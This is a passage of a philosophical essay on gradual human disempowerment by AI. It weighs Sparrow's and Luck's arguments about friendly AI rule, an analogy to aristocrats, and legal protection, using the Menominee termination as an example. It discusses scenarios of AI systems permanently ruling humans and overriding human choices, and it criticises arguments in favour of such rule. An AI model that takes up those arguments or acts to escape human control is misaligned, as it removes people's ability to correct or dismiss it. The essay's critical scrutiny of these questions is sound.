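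Under Forst's right to justification, the arrangement is easier to defend at the time of the vote than later. The voters accepted the reasons for it, so it is hard to say that it wronged them then. But the right also lets people challenge the rules they live under, and one good answer doesn't settle every later question. If the AI does something in thirty years that nobody expected, the voters will be able to ask why but not to reject the answer.

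The voters' children have a stronger complaint, because they never agreed. Every generation makes some permanent decisions for the next, such as letting a species die out, but it usually leaves its children the power to make decisions of their own. The voters would need a reason that their children could accept. Being tired of politics wouldn't be enough, but preventing a war that would have killed the children might be. It is clear that the voters owe this justification, because they made the decision, whereas in gradual disempowerment it is unclear who owes it.

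### Being ruled by something better

In online debates about gradual disempowerment, some people object that losing power is fine if something wiser and kinder takes over. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's theory to answer that people under a friendly AI would be like pets, even if it treated them kindly. The AI might ask people what they want and listen carefully, but Sparrow thinks power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason", meaning that the powerful must justify what they do and people can stop them if the justification fails. A superintelligent AI could defeat any attempt to stop it, so people would have to rely on its goodwill. Sparrow adds that they would try hard to please it, as dogs do with their owners. He thinks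 even an AI guaranteed never to want to hurt people would dominate them, because it could hurt them if it wanted to.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that by this argument people should also hope that God doesn't exist, since God could interfere in anyone's choices and nobody could overthrow him. Luck thinks those who would welcome God's existence should conclude that they want the best amount of freedom, which may be less than the maximum. In Luck's example, humanity grows decadent and decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxuries. An AI able to act against human interests would prevent this, and Luck thinks it is plainly better than an AI that never could and so would let the attacks happen. Parents also dominate their children, and nobody thinks they should give up all such power.

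Luck is right that freedom from domination isn't the only thing that matters, but Luck's examples support much less than permanent rule by AI. The example of the aliens shows that someone should be able to stop a massacre. Police officers can stop a murder without controlling what the murderer eats, and a court can restrain the police. Parents' power is supposed to end when their children grow up. Luck defines God as perfectly good, but nobody can make a machine good by definition, so people would have to find out whether it was good and keep checking. Luck isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler.

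The objection therefore has a problem with its claim that the AI rules better. If people can tell that it does and can dismiss it when it stops doing so, they have delegated power revocably, which no one in this dispute opposes. If they can't dismiss it, they may learn that it has become worse but be unable to do anything about it. The objection can still succeed in an emergency, when human government is dangerous enough to justify that risk, but even then people would suffer a loss, though one they had good reason to accept.

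Some people make the objection without claiming that AI rules in our interest. They point out that aristocrats lost power during the Industrial Revolution while most other people gained, and hardly anyone regrets it. If AI systems have interests that matter morally, their gains might outweigh human losses in the same way. This could show that disempowerment is acceptable overall, but not that it is harmless to people. Aristocrats also typically kept their votes and the protection of the courts. They became less powerful than everyone else combined, and the remaining objection says this is already true of each of us.

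### Weak individuals and strong laws

One objection to counting human disempowerment as a harm is that the law could protect people after AI systems become much more powerful than humans, as it now protects each person from everyone else combined. If the rest of the world decided to kill someone and take her house, she couldn't stop them, but she doesn't worry about this because the law protects her. On this view, humans could live on property and investments, as retired people do.

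The objection is correct that being relatively weak isn't a harm in itself, and it also answers part of Sparrow's argument. A strong neighbour could hurt me if he wanted to, but he isn't my master, because he would go to prison for it. AI systems could conceivably be under similar restraints. Bales mentions that a group of AI systems might develop institutions that limit what its members can do to humans, for example if some of them cared about human flourishing.

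The difficulty is that her protection depends on who keeps the law in force. "Everyone else combined" consists of separate people who are each as weak as she is and need the same protection, so they have a reason to defend hers. Retired people can vote, and most workers expect to retire. People also staff the courts and the police. If humans no longer did any of this work, and AI systems didn't need the laws that protect humans, those laws would depend on the continued goodwill of whoever could change them. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI systems might write laws too complex for people to use without AI assistance.

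The Menominee, a Native American tribe in Wisconsin, had legal protection of this sort for their land and sawmill under treaties and federal law. In 1954 Congress passed an act to end the tribe's federal recognition, which it lost in 1961. The reservation became a county, its hospital closed, and the tribe began to sell land to pay its taxes. The Menominee organised, lobbied and protested, and in 1973 Congress restored their recognition. As a few thousand people in a country of 200 million, they relied heavily on the law. But they regained its protection because they could still vote, go to court and win support from politicians who had something to gain by helping them. People who had lost all influence could have the same rights on paper, but they would have no way to recover them after a repeal.
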